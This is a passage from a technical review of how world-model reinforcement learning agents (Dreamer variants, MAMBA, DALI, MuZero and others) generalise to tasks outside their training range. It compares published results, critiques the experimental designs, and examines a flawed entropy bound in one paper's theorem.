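| Escape Room | 80 | 71 | 73 | 74 | 20 / 4 |
| Rooms-3 | 108 | 159 | 143 | 156 | 100 / 6 |
| Rooms-4 | 85 | Unclear | 120 | 137 | 100 / 6 |
| Rooms-5 | 72 | 1 | 94 | 113 | 100 / 6 |
| Rooms-6 | 65 | −11 | 71 | 94.5 | 100 / 6 |
| Reacher-1 | 596 | 474 | 503 | 656 | 150 / 10 |
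| Reacher-2 | 404 | 47 | 218 | 286 | 150 / 10 |
| Reacher-3 | 391 | 0 | 77 | 325 | 150 / 10 |
| Reacher-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 78 | 150 / 10 |

Point navigation is a version of the half-circle task with two episodes of 100 steps. In Escape Room, the agent must find a hidden door in a circular wall. In Reacher-N, a two-jointed arm must touch N hidden goals in a fixed order, over three episodes of 300 or 400 steps.

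The clearest advantage of the Dreamer-based methods is that they need 5 to 17 times fewer steps than VariBAD. On point navigation, MAMBA's changes made almost no difference. They mattered more in problems with several goals, where the agent has more to remember. In Rooms-8, which is not in the table, MAMBA scored 56, while Dreamer and RL² both scored 29.

The paper says RL² outperformed MAMBA only on Escape Room, but in its own figures RL² is also well ahead on Reacher-2 and Reacher-3. Results on Reacher with several goals vary a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation for MAMBA of 90 on Reacher-2 and 61 on Reacher-4. VariBAD's low scores may be partly due to poor settings, since three configurations from earlier work gave returns of 474, 105 and 20 on Reacher-1.

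Rimon and colleagues also compared returns episode by episode on Reacher-1. MAMBA and the original DreamerV3 performed about equally well in the first episode, but MAMBA did better in the second and third. Apparently both had learned to search for the goal, and MAMBA was better at using what it had found. We would expect this if encoding whole trials improves memory, but the original DreamerV3 also differed in having larger networks.

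MAMBA still outperformed Dreamer when the agent received only images. It scored 216 on a one-goal Reacher, against 63 for Dreamer, with standard deviations of about 65 for both. It scored 138 against Dreamer's 111 on Panda Reacher, in which a seven-jointed arm looks for a hidden goal. It also did better on a simulated humanoid that had to walk in an unknown direction (2,406 against 2,096). The two performed equally well on point navigation with random wind.

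### Held-out tasks from the same distribution

Each result comes from 1,000 held-out tasks, but the paper describes no change in how they are drawn, so they are fresh samples from the training distribution. Many of the tasks are probably not new. With four possible corners per room, Rooms-3 has only 64 different tasks and Rooms-6 has 4,096, so a test set of 1,000 must repeat tasks in Rooms-3.

A test on OOD tasks needs test tasks that are deliberately kept separate from the training tasks. For example, Kim and colleagues train a simulated ant to run in four directions and test it only on directions in between. In another test, they train a robot arm on goals in an inner region and test it on goals outside that region. A similar test in Rooms-N would have been easy to set up by leaving some combinations of corners out of training.

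MAMBA's results therefore show that a world model can learn to search efficiently and remember what it found within the family of tasks it was trained on. They provide no evidence about goals in locations where none appeared during training, or about new dynamics. MAMBA's average return fell when the MrCoM experiments widened the range of body sizes.

### Does the recurrent state hold the belief?

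Treating Dreamer as a meta-learner assumes that its latent state can serve as a belief about the task. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes the distribution over Dreamer's stochastic state $z_t$ as the agent's belief. Dreamer's design allows the latent state to encode a belief about the task, but training does not guarantee that it will.

One way to check is to train a second network, called a probe, to read the belief from the agent's memory. *ContraBAR* (Choshen and Tamar, 2023) did this on Panda Reacher. Its agent learns its memory by distinguishing true future observations from those of other trajectories, without reconstructing images. The probe received the memory and a position, and predicted whether the goal was there. At first, its predictions were uniform over the half-circle of possible goals. They fell to zero where the arm had already searched, and all uncertainty disappeared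 once the arm reached the goal.

Choshen and Tamar also prove that, with perfect training and enough data, such a memory predicts the next state and reward as accurately as the full history does. The proof covers only histories that can occur in a task with positive prior probability, so it does not apply to any other history that an OOD task produces.

A successful probe is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe may do the inference itself. Suppose an agent's memory lists the doors it has opened. A probe could compute the right belief from this list even if the agent never had. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, found that exact beliefs in simple bandit problems could often be recovered from untrained recurrent networks about as well as from trained ones. They suspect that an untrained network gives nearly every history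 its own internal state, from which a flexible probe can work out the belief.

A stricter test also maps in the other direction, from the exact belief to the network's state. For a coin of unknown bias, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to the same belief, because only the counts matter. If a network has different states for the two sequences, no function of the belief can produce both states. Mikulik and colleagues found that their trained agents behaved almost exactly like Bayes-optimal ones but often failed this reverse test, probably because their states contained unnecessary details of the history.

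In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) applied the two-way test to an agent that learns by prediction. The agent's recurrent layer of 256 units feeds a bottleneck layer of 4 to 16 numbers, which is trained to predict the next observation and reward. The policy receives only the bottleneck. The comparison agent, a version of RL², has the same layers but learns only from reward.

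The six classes of test problem were simple enough that exact beliefs could be computed. In one, called Tiger, the agent must choose between two doors, one hiding a treasure (reward 10) and the other a tiger (reward −100). The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and unreliable information about the tiger's location. In some versions the tiger moves. In the "oracle bandit", one of ten levers gives a reward of 5 and the others give 1. An eleventh lever never gives more than the others, but the size of its reward reveals which lever gives 5.

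The table gives the error, multiplied by 100, in predicting the network's state from the exact belief.

| Problem | RL², bottleneck | Predictive agent, bottleneck | RL², recurrent layer | Predictive agent, recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.4 | 0.8 | 11.4 | 21.4 |
| Moving tiger, 70% accurate listening | 7.1 | 2.3 | 35.4 | 20.7 |
| Oracle bandit | 51.3 | 2.3 | 53.7 | 39.3 |
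| Cart with a hidden goal | 30.5 | 13.2 | 36.0 | 32.8 |

Learning by prediction brought the bottleneck much closer to the exact belief. It also improved behaviour in harder problems. In the oracle bandit, only the predictive agent learned the best strategy. But the predictive agent's recurrent layer remained far from the belief, and in the two-armed bandit it was further away than RL²'s recurrent layer.

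Kuo and colleagues did not test Dreamer or MAMBA, so the comparison with them is indirect. Like the predictive agent, Dreamer learns its memory by predicting one step ahead, without gradients from the policy. But Dreamer's policy takes both the large recurrent state $h_t$ and $z_t$ as input. If $h_t$ resembles the recurrent layer in these experiments, it contains the belief and many other details of the history. Those details need not harm performance on familiar tasks, but a policy that relies on them could perform poorly on unfamiliar ones.

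### Two small tests of generalisation

Kuo and colleagues also tested whether a more belief-like state generalises better. They trained agents on the moving-tiger problem with listening that was 70% accurate, then tested them at 80% without further training. The predictive agent's return was −15.9, close to optimal, while RL²'s was −25.6. Some of this difference probably existed before the shift, because RL² was already below the optimum at 70%.

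The shift was also in the safer direction. If the tiger stays put, two agreeing sounds that are each 80% accurate justify 94% confidence in its location. An agent that assumes 70% accuracy would be only 84% confident, so it may listen more often than necessary, with a penalty of 1 each time. Kuo and colleagues do not report a test with the accuracies reversed, where the agent would be too confident and might open the tiger's door.

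In their other test, the two task distributions had disjoint supports. The agents first trained on oracle bandits in which the best lever was one of the first five, then on bandits in which it was one of the other five. The predictive agent learned the new tasks faster than RL². This is evidence of easier retraining but not of zero-shot generalisation, and Kuo and colleagues call for a more comprehensive evaluation on OOD tasks.

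An accurate belief may not be enough for such tasks, because it is accurate only relative to the training prior. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) gives an example from supervised learning, in which a recurrent network was trained to learn new functions made up of three particular frequencies. When it later received signals at other frequencies, it did not fit them at all. A Bayesian learner certain that only those three frequencies can occur would do the same, just as the agent with a prior of zero on the fourth door never opens it.

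## Dreamer under gravity, string length and motor strength outside the training range

Like MIER's running robots, an agent under unfamiliar gravity receives evidence of the change at almost every step. Its world model may still infer the change incorrectly or make poor predictions from that evidence, because it was trained on only a limited range of gravity values.

*Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2020) studied this problem before anyone had tried it with Dreamer. Its method, CaDM, uses an encoder to turn the last 5 or 10 state changes and actions into a vector of ten numbers, which a dynamics model uses to predict several steps ahead. A second model predicts the current state from the next one, to keep the vector from fitting only the forward dynamics of the training tasks. The agent then plans with the forward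 model and a known reward function. On a simulated cheetah, the average return was 8,264 when body mass and joint damping were within the training range of 0.75 to 1.25 times their normal values. It fell to 7,087 when they were 0.4–0.5 or 1.5–1.6 times normal, and to 4,662 at 0.2–0.3 or 1.7–1.8 times. Without the context vector, the same kind of planner got 4,347, 2,020 and 1,422 in these three ranges. The vector improved returns in every range, but they still fell as the test values moved further from the training values.

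### Giving Dreamer the true parameters

In *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of Dreamer on such changes. *Before We Adapt* (2026) still describes the zero-shot generalisation of world models as relatively underexplored in continual learning, where an agent meets one task after another.

Prasanna and colleagues start with an easier version of the problem, in which the agent can receive the true physical parameters $w$. It then has nothing to infer about the task, so any remaining failure must have another cause. They compare four agents:

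- The default agent is plain Dreamer, trained on a single task with standard parameters.
- The hidden-context agent is plain Dreamer trained on 100 sampled parameter settings, without access to the values. Roboticists call this domain randomisation.
- The concatenation agent receives the values as part of each observation.
- The contextual Dreamer, or cRSSM, receives the values in its memory update, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, w)$, and also in the decoder, the reward and continuation predictors, the actor and the critic.

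The last two agents differ mainly in how they get the parameter values during imagined trajectories. Imagination involves no observations, so the concatenation agent has to keep the values in its latent state from the first imagined step to the last, while the cRSSM receives them at every step.

The test problems were CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and Walker, in which a two-legged robot must walk forwards. Each agent trained with ten random seeds and received either images or state features such as positions and speeds. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and a score of 1 matches a Dreamer agent trained on the test task itself or, if no such agent existed, on the nearest task that had one. This scaling corrects for some test tasks being inherently harder than others. The table gives scores outside the training range.

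| Problem and changed parameter | Default | Hidden | Concatenation | cRSSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, features, pole length | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| CartPole, images, pole length | 0.059 | 0.169 | 0.210 | 0.374 |
| CartPole, images, gravity | 0.938 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Walker, features, motor strength | 0.479 | 0.571 | 0.597 | 0.674 |
| Walker, features, gravity and motor strength | 0.520 | 0.764 | 0.727 | 0.677 |
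| Walker, images, gravity and motor strength | 0.503 | 0.666 | 0.724 | 0.691 |

Training on varied tasks helped in every row, even when the agent never received the parameters. Giving the agent the true parameters helped less consistently. On Walker with state features and two changed parameters, the hidden-context agent did best of the three agents trained on varied tasks, and the cRSSM did worst.

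In CartPole, an unfamiliar pole length is easy to handle with state features and very hard with images. Even the default agent scored 0.995 with features, so the control problem itself can't be the obstacle. More likely, the world model cannot represent the unfamiliar pole. When Prasanna and colleagues had the models reconstruct images of poles shorter or longer than any in training, the concatenation agent's decoder produced the shortest or longest training pole. The cRSSM produced a slightly blurred, shorter pole in the first case and added some pixels to the top of the longest training pole in the second. They think the concatenation agent is confined to familiar lengths because Dreamer's stochastic state $z_t$ consists of discrete values.

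### DALI: inferring the parameters from recent steps

A real robot rarely has a sensor for friction or motor wear. Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, therefore replace the true parameters with an estimate. Their method, DALI, adds an encoder $g$ to DreamerV3 that reads the last $K$ steps and outputs eight numbers:

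$$m_t = g(o_{t-K:t},\, a_{t-K:t-1}).$$

The encoder is a small transformer and adds only about 4% to the number of parameters in the system. It receives observations $o$ and actions $a$ but no rewards, because the reward function is the same in every task. The main training loss is the error of a separate small network $f$ that predicts the next observation:

$$L_{\text{FD}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,o_{t+1} - f(o_t, a_t, m_t)\,\big\|^2.$$

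The predictor already has the current observation and action, so $m_t$ reduces the error only by adding information they lack. If the observation includes positions and speeds, the missing information is mostly the physics of the task. A single image doesn't show speed, so with images $m_t$ may also have to describe the current motion.

An optional second loss, which Röder and colleagues call cross-modal regularisation, links $m_t$ to Dreamer's stochastic state through two learned matrices:

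$$L_{\text{cross}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|z_t - W_z m_t\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|m_t - W_m z_t\|^2.$$

This loss is meant to keep $m_t$ informative and consistent with the world model. A constant $m_t$ would make the first term large, because it could not reproduce a changing $z_t$. But $z_t$ changes with each observation, while gravity stays fixed for the whole episode. The loss therefore also rewards $m_t$ for describing the agent's current situation, so $m_t$ is unlikely to be a pure estimate of the physical parameters.

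Dreamer can receive $m_t$ in two ways. Shallow integration gives it only to the encoder, which then computes $z_t$ from $h_t$, $o_t$ and $m_t$. The information reaches the memory one step later, through $z_t$. Deep integration gives $m_t$ directly to the memory update, the decoder, the reward and continuation predictors, the actor and the critic, as the cRSSM does with the true parameters. In deep integration, $m_t$ stays fixed during each imagined trajectory.

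Unlike VariBAD's encoder, DALI's outputs a single vector, $m_t$, without a spread. At the start of an episode, most of the window is padding, but $m_t$ does not explicitly indicate how little evidence it is based on.

### Ball-in-Cup and Walker

In Ball-in-Cup, the agent moves a cup with a ball hanging from it on a string and has to swing the ball into the cup. Röder and colleagues varied gravity and string length in this problem, and gravity and motor strength in Walker:

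| Parameter | Training range | Test values outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 4.9–14.7 | 0.98–4.9 and 14.7–19.6 |
| String length | 0.15–0.45 | 0.03–0.15 and 0.45–0.6 |
| Motor strength | 0.5–1.5 | 0.1–0.5 and 1.5–2.0 |

The agents trained on 100 sampled settings in which one or both parameters varied. Training lasted 200,000 steps in Ball-in-Cup and 500,000 in Walker, and each experiment used ten seeds. The scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results to limit the effect of unusually good or bad runs.

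Inside the training range, every method scored between 0.92 and 0.95 in Ball-in-Cup and between 0.94 and 0.97 in Walker. The table below gives the scores outside that range. "Dreamer" is plain DreamerV3 with varied training tasks, and its scores in the first three rows were calculated from the percentage gains in the paper. The last row comes from a smaller additional experiment with a four-legged robot, Quadruped, under the same changes as Walker.

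| Problem | Dreamer | True parameters, shallow | True parameters, deep | DALI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-in-Cup, features | 0.198 | 0.227 | 0.278 | 0.372 |
| Ball-in-Cup, images | 0.139 | 0.187 | 0.242 | 0.273 |
| Walker, features | 0.751 | 0.702 | 0.749 | 0.781 |
| Quadruped, features | 0.220 | 0.317 | 0.258 | 0.389 |

DALI's largest gain over Dreamer is in Ball-in-Cup with images, where it scores 0.273 to Dreamer's 0.139, an improvement of 96%. DALI scores 0.944 inside the training range, so it still loses about 70% of its performance outside it. The gain is also not very reliable from run to run. Röder and colleagues estimate that a random DALI run has an above 60% chance of beating a random Dreamer run in these tests, and call the advantage moderate.

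The DALI column also combines scores from different variants. Shallow integration with the cross-modal loss was best in Ball-in-Cup, shallow integration without the loss in Walker, and deep integration with the loss in Quadruped. Someone who had to choose one variant in advance would probably not get all of these scores.

Röder and colleagues attribute Walker's much smaller drop partly to its test motor strengths being closer to the training range than the string lengths are. Relative to the default values, however, the ranges are identical, since all three parameters vary between 0.5 and 1.5 times the default in training and go down to 0.1 times and up to 2 times in the test. They also argue, more convincingly, that motor strength simply scales the force at each joint, whereas gravity and string length together change the timing of the whole movement.

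For small swings, a ball on a taut string of length $\ell$ has a period of about $2\pi\sqrt{\ell/g}$. If lengths are in metres and gravity is in metres per second squared, periods range from roughly 0.63 to 1.9 seconds in the training tasks and from roughly 0.25 to 4.9 seconds in the test tasks. Ball-in-Cup also gives a reward only while the ball is in the cup, so an agent with slightly wrong timing may earn nothing, whereas a walker with a clumsy gait still earns part of its reward.

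Performance was better when both parameters had varied in training and only one was outside its training range in the test. With state features, DALI scored 0.683 in Ball-in-Cup in this setting, compared with about 0.45 for Dreamer.

### When an estimate beats the true parameters

Surprisingly, DALI can beat an agent that receives the exact values of gravity and string length. Röder and colleagues suggest that agents with the true parameters overfit to the training values. In the test, these agents receive inputs that their networks have never processed, such as a gravity of 19.6, and training doesn't determine how the networks respond to them.

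An inferred vector might avoid this problem when an unfamiliar task resembles a familiar one. For example, doubling both gravity and string length leaves the period of small swings unchanged. An agent given the true parameters then receives two unfamiliar numbers, while an encoder that works from the motion receives swings with a familiar period, although the distances are larger. Röder and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they could by checking whether the vectors from such tasks fall among those from the training tasks.

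Another weakness of the comparison is that DALI's vector, a second summary of the last $K$ steps, may carry useful information about the current movement as well as replacing the true parameters. An agent given both the true parameters and such a summary would be a fairer baseline, but the experiments don't include one.

A later paper, *Shaping Persistent Representations from Independent Interactions* (Dai, Fang et al., 2026), makes it less likely that DALI's advantage comes from precise estimates of the physics. It adapted DALI's context encoder to a simple simulated system and compared predictions 32 steps ahead using different context vectors. The error was about 20 times as large with DALI's vector as with CaDM's, even though DALI's encoder had received eight times as many training updates. The test used a different problem and only one component of DALI, so it is weak evidence about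 returns in Ball-in-Cup.

The same paper shows that accurate physical parameters are not always the most useful input for a neural network. In this simple system, a decoder could recover the parameters from the learned context almost perfectly, yet a predictor that received the learned context directly had a 23% lower error than one that received the decoded parameters. In another system, with two balls joined by a spring, the predictor that received the learned context did 2% worse.

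Agents given the true parameters scored higher than DALI in several of its tests. In Walker with images, the best of them scored 0.777 outside the training range, and DALI scored 0.758. They also led in Ball-in-Cup with images when only one parameter was outside its range (0.625 against 0.603), and in Walker under the same condition with either images or state features. Röder and colleagues think that exact values help a model interpret images, from which physical parameters are harder to infer. That fits these results with images but not the Walker result with state features. It also doesn't explain why DALI led in Ball-in-Cup with images when the test was entirely outside the training range.

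### Theorem 1 and its negative entropy

Röder and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for a separate encoder. Dreamer's memory $h_t$ has a fixed size and has to hold the agent's current situation as well as the task's parameters, so they expect it to lose information about the parameters. Their Theorem 1 assumes that observations far apart in time become nearly independent, at a rate $\lambda$. It also assumes that the dynamics change smoothly with the parameters and that the policy explores enough to tell tasks apart. An encoder trained on roughly $1/\delta^2$ windows, each with a length of at least the order of $\log(1/\delta)/\lambda$, then satisfies

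$$I(w; m_t) \ge (1-\delta)\,\mathcal{H}(w).$$

Here $I(w; m_t)$ is the mutual information between the parameters $w$ and DALI's vector $m_t$, and $\mathcal{H}(w)$ is the entropy of $w$. If $w$ had finitely many possible values, like the location of a reward behind one of three doors, $\mathcal{H}(w)$ would be all the information there is about $w$, and the inequality would mean that $m_t$ captures nearly all of it.

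Gravity and string length are continuous, however, so $\mathcal{H}(w)$ is a differential entropy, which behaves differently. For a parameter spread uniformly over an interval, it is the logarithm of the interval's width. The training ranges give these values:

- Gravity has a width of 9.8, so its entropy is $\ln 9.8 \approx 2.28$.
- Motor strength has a width of 1, so its entropy is 0.
- String length has a width of 0.3, so its entropy is $\ln 0.3 \approx -1.20$.

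Mutual information is never negative, so for string length and motor strength the inequality holds for any encoder, including one that always outputs the same vector. The result also depends on the unit of measurement. In centimetres, the string's range has a width of 30 and an entropy of 3.40, so the theorem requires a lot of information about the same strings.

When gravity and string length both vary, their joint entropy is $\ln(9.8 \times 0.3) \approx 1.08$. An encoder could reach this figure by locating gravity within an interval about 3.3 wide, without learning anything about the string. For gravity alone, reaching 2.28 only requires narrowing the range from a width of 9.8 to about 1. That would be useful, but a continuous parameter can contain far more information.

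The formal statement in the paper's appendix requires the entropy to be finite but does not require it to be positive, so it allows the problematic cases. One step of the proof divides the possible parameters into $N$ points with $\log N \approx \mathcal{H}(w)$, which gives about ten points for gravity, one for motor strength and 0.3 for string length. Another step, about Dreamer's memory, covers only positive and zero entropy. For zero entropy, the conclusion is that the memory contains no information about the parameter. The same conclusion is drawn for DALI's memory, so if the proof were right, neither agent's memory could hold any information about motor strength in Walker.

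The proof also assumes that different tasks can be distinguished at some minimum rate. This conflicts with the assumption of smooth dynamics, because nearly equal values of gravity produce nearly identical movements. Both assumptions can hold only for a coarse grid of values. A theorem about such a grid would avoid negative entropy, but its guarantee would depend on the grid's spacing.

Theorem 1 also includes two claims about Dreamer. The first is that DALI's memory contains at least as much information about the parameters as Dreamer's, up to a small error. This claim applies to deep integration, but the main experiments use shallow integration. The second is that DALI needs less data by a factor of $T/K$, where $T$ is the episode length. In the paper's example, with 1,000-step episodes and 64-step windows, this factor is about 16. But the comparison is with a hypothetical estimator that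 uses whole episodes, whereas DreamerV3 trains on 64-step pieces.

A repaired version of the theorem would still not explain the results outside the training range, because it assumes that $w$ comes from the training distribution. An encoder could satisfy the inequality and be excellent for gravities between 4.9 and 14.7, but still give a misleading vector at 19.6. The theorem also does not bound the agent's return, as Röder and colleagues acknowledge. Theorem 1 concerns only the first of three steps that Dai and colleagues separate: the context has to contain the relevant information, the predictor has to use it, and using it has to improve task performance.

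### Changing one of the eight numbers

To find out what DALI's vector represents, Röder and colleagues changed one of its eight numbers at a time and compared the trajectories that the world model then imagined. The test in Ball-in-Cup worked as follows:

1. Infer $m_t$ from a window of 50 steps and imagine a trajectory.
2. Increase one number in $m_t$ by one standard deviation and imagine another trajectory from the same observation.
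3. Repeat this 2,500 times for each number, and train classifiers to tell the original trajectories from the altered ones.
4. Take the number whose changes are easiest to detect and examine its effect with all actions set to zero, so that the ball swings freely.

Changing the sixth number had the clearest effect. The imagined ball hung higher and swung faster, and its vertical speed peaked earlier and higher. Röder and colleagues conclude that this number represents a combination of stronger gravity and a shorter string. A combination is plausible because the timing of small swings depends only on the ratio of gravity to string length. But a shorter string alone would also make the ball swing faster, so the test does not show a separate effect of gravity.

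In Walker, Röder and colleagues changed the third number and left the policy in control. The robot fell over in both imagined trajectories, but it got up and walked only in the altered one. They attribute this to stronger motors. Weaker gravity could have a similar effect, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

The classifiers can show that a number consistently influences the imagined trajectory, but they would also detect a consistent change that violated the laws of physics. The evidence for physical plausibility comes from the example trajectories. Dai and colleagues use a stricter test for their own method. They replace the context with one from a system with a different mass, for example, and compare the new predictions with a simulation that uses that mass. For mass, drag and stiffness, the predictions were more accurate when the context matched the simulated system.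 A similar test of DALI with gravity at 19.6 would show whether its world model predicts unfamiliar physics correctly or only changes its predictions in the right direction.

Some later systems build physical laws into the model instead of having a network learn them. An equation of motion can remain valid outside the training range, so the agent only has to estimate its parameters. *Ego-Dynamics-Augmented World Model for Autonomous Driving with Zero-Shot Cross-Embodiment Adaptation* (2026) combines standard equations of vehicle motion with learned corrections. Its zero-shot tests include a bus with a longer wheelbase than any training vehicle and a microcar with a shorter one. *DreamSAC* (2026) uses a world model based on Hamiltonian mechanics, which describes motion in terms of energy. It earned more reward than DreamerV3 on Walker and a simulated cheetah with unfamiliar physical properties,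 but only after fine-tuning.

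## Same dynamics, new layout or reward: FourRooms, MuZero and Task Aware Dreamer

A new layout or reward function, unlike a change in gravity, doesn't alter the rules of motion that a world model has learned. The model should therefore be able to predict the new task without further training, but in practice the rules it learns are often tied to the places where it learned them. If the reward function is new, the agent also has to find out what it is.

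### One room for training, three for testing

In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu study this in FourRooms, a grid world with four rooms of 13 × 13 cells. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward one cell, and it stays in place if an obstacle blocks it. These rules are the same in every room, but the obstacles differ.

Mesbah and Wu trained two model-based agents in a single room for 100,000 steps, with six random seeds. Dyna-Q learns a one-step model and uses its predictions as extra experience for estimating the value of each action. TD-MPC encodes each observation as a latent vector, predicts how that vector changes, and plans three steps ahead. With all weights frozen, the test covered every action in every free cell and direction of the other rooms. It compared the squared prediction error $E_c$ with the average error in the training room:

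$$G_c = \log_{10}\left(E_c / \bar E_{\text{train}}\right).$$

A gap of 0 means the model predicts as well as it did on average in training, and a gap of 2 means its squared error is 100 times as large.

The agents received one of three kinds of observation:

- Position observations contain two global coordinates and the agent's direction.
- Distance observations contain the direction and the distances to the nearest obstacle or wall in front, behind, to the left and to the right.
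- Combined observations contain all of these.

With position observations, both agents' errors rose in the new rooms, especially where the coordinates were furthest from those in training. The errors were much more stable with distance observations, and the combined observations gave results in between.

These are relative errors, so we can't tell from them how much worse a planner would perform. One cell is about 0.013 wide in the scaled coordinates. A gap of 2 would mean a typical error of 0.001, less than a tenth of a cell, if the squared error in training were 10⁻⁸, but more than two cells if it were 10⁻⁵. The study did not measure returns in the new rooms.

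### Why distances transfer and coordinates do not

If the training room covers horizontal coordinates 0 to 12, the scaled coordinate lies between about −0.67 and −0.51 during training, and between −0.50 and −0.35 in the next room. The correct rule adds or subtracts 0.013 when the agent moves forward horizontally. But a network trained only on the first range can learn many functions that match this rule within that range and deviate from it outside.

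Walls add another difficulty, because a model with position observations has to memorise where they are, for example that an agent at coordinate 12 cannot move further right. In a new room, the observation doesn't show where the walls are, so even a model that had learned the rule of motion perfectly would make mistakes next to them.

With distance observations, the same rules apply everywhere, and the model needs no coordinates to apply them. If an obstacle is directly ahead, moving forward changes nothing. Otherwise the distance in front falls by one cell and the distance behind rises by one. When the agent turns left, the old left distance becomes the new front distance, and the other three rotate the same way.

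The distances to the sides are harder to predict because they can jump when the agent passes the end of an obstacle. A model with distance observations can therefore still make mistakes in a new layout. The agent also can't tell from distances alone which room it is in, so they may not be enough to find a goal at a fixed location.

The rooms differ in both location and layout, so Mesbah and Wu ran controls that changed only one at a time. In the translation test, they moved the training room, with all its obstacles, by 26 or 39 cells. Position-based predictions got worse as the shift grew, while distance-based predictions stayed far more stable. The distance-based result is almost guaranteed because moving the whole room leaves every distance unchanged, so they treat the distance observations as an optimistic reference case. In the layout test, they kept the location and changed the obstacles.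 With position observations, this test mostly measures how much worse predictions get without information about where the new obstacles are.

The combined observations are probably closest to a real robot's, which would mix useful and irrelevant information. They include everything a model needs to predict most moves in a new room, but training data from one room contain no evidence that the model should ignore the coordinates.

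### Reading TD-MPC's latent vectors

TD-MPC learns its own representation, so it could discard the coordinates. To check, Mesbah and Wu trained linear probes in the training room to read the agent's direction and its position within the room from the latent vectors, then applied them unchanged in the other rooms. They trained another probe on data from all four rooms to identify which room the agent was in. Finally, they paired states with the same local position and direction in two rooms and measured how similarly the latent vectors were arranged.

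The direction and position probes did not always work in new rooms, and the latent vectors of matching states became less similar. The largest failures came after translations when observations included position. Every observation explicitly includes direction, so if a direction probe works in one room but not in another, the encoder has mixed direction with information about the place.

### Mazes with visible walls

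Training in several layouts, with the walls visible, makes a model more likely to learn general rules. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a latent dynamics model on random movements in 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes. The model receives a top-down image of the maze and the agent's velocity. To reach a goal, a planner tries out action sequences in the model and picks the one whose predicted states are closest to the goal in latent space.

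This planner generalised to new mazes after training on as few as five. Five model-free methods failed to generalise this way, although all could reach a 100% success rate when trained and tested in a single maze. Their success rates also fell as the test mazes became less like the training ones, while the planner's held up. But in a simpler two-room environment with plenty of good data, the planner reached only 80% of its goals, compared with 86–100% for the model-free methods. It also took about 100 times as long to run.

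Sobal and colleagues then gave the planner the new task of escaping a pursuer in the two-room environment. They left the model unchanged and reversed the sign of the planning cost, so that the planner maximised the distance to the pursuer. The planner did better than HILP, the only model-free method in the comparison that could attempt the task. This is the clearest case for reusing a world model under a new reward, but the agent did not have to discover the new objective because the designer supplied it.

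Visible walls help only if the encoder represents them correctly. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 simulated tasks and held out ten others. In one failure they describe, the model reconstructs an unfamiliar maze with the agent and goal in the right places but the walls of a training maze. A planner would then search for a path through the wrong maze. Similarly, in the contextual Dreamer experiments, a decoder replaced an unfamiliar pole with the longest one from training.

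Hansen and Wang found that errors were concentrated in states with little training data, often near the edge of the data's coverage. They address this by collecting more data where the model is least reliable. With this approach, the model could adapt to a completely new environment after as few as 50 real trajectories, though this involves further training and so is not zero-shot.

### Dreamer 4 in other parts of Minecraft

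A model may also learn what a new place looks like without learning how actions work there. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) tested whether such a model can transfer the effects of actions from elsewhere. Their agent, Dreamer 4, replaces the recurrent world model of earlier versions with a transformer that generates video. They trained it on 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft.

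The game has three dimensions: the Overworld has forests and oceans, the Nether is full of lava and red blocks, and the End has yellow blocks and black towers. The model trained on videos of all three but received the players' mouse and keyboard actions only for the Overworld. The test supplied actions in the Nether and the End and compared 16 predicted frames, or 0.8 seconds of play, with the real video.

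Hafner and colleagues scored the predictions on a scale where 0% is the score of a model trained without actions and 100% is the score of a model trained with all of them. Dreamer 4 scored 76% for pixel accuracy and 80% for structural similarity. Most of what it had learned about the effects of actions therefore carried over to places where it had never received actions.

The places were not new to the model, which had trained on videos of them. In an earlier experiment without Nether videos, it predicted poorly from Nether images. The test also measured the accuracy of short videos, not the success of an agent. It supports the fairly specific conclusion that a model can combine action effects learned in one place with appearances learned in another.

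Dreamer 4 needed few examples of actions for this kind of learning. With actions for 100 of the 2,541 hours, it scored 85% and 100% on ordinary held-out videos. With actions for 10 hours, it scored 53% and 75%.

### MuZero on new game levels

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker et al., 2021) compared how MuZero handles new layouts and new tasks. MuZero plans by searching through possible futures in a learned model. This model predicts only rewards, values and good actions and, unlike Dreamer's, does not reconstruct observations.

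The researchers first trained MuZero on 500 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games and tested it on new levels from the same generator. Scores are normalised so that 1 is the benchmark's maximum. A model-free agent with a similar network scored 0.36. That agent scored 0.45 when it also learned a model but did not plan with it, and MuZero scored 0.50. Learning a model therefore produced most of the gain, and planning added the rest.

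The team then added self-supervised losses, which train the model to predict more about the environment than its rewards. A reconstruction loss trains it to reproduce the image, a contrastive loss to pick out the true future observation from among others, and a self-predictive loss to predict its own future latent vectors. The table gives test scores for different numbers of training levels.

| Training levels | MuZero | With reconstruction | With contrastive loss | With self-prediction |
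|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

With 10 training levels, MuZero scored 0.73 on those levels and almost nothing on new ones. The extra losses barely helped with 10 levels but became useful with at least 100. The results for 10 and 100 levels come from a single random seed, so small differences between the losses mean little.

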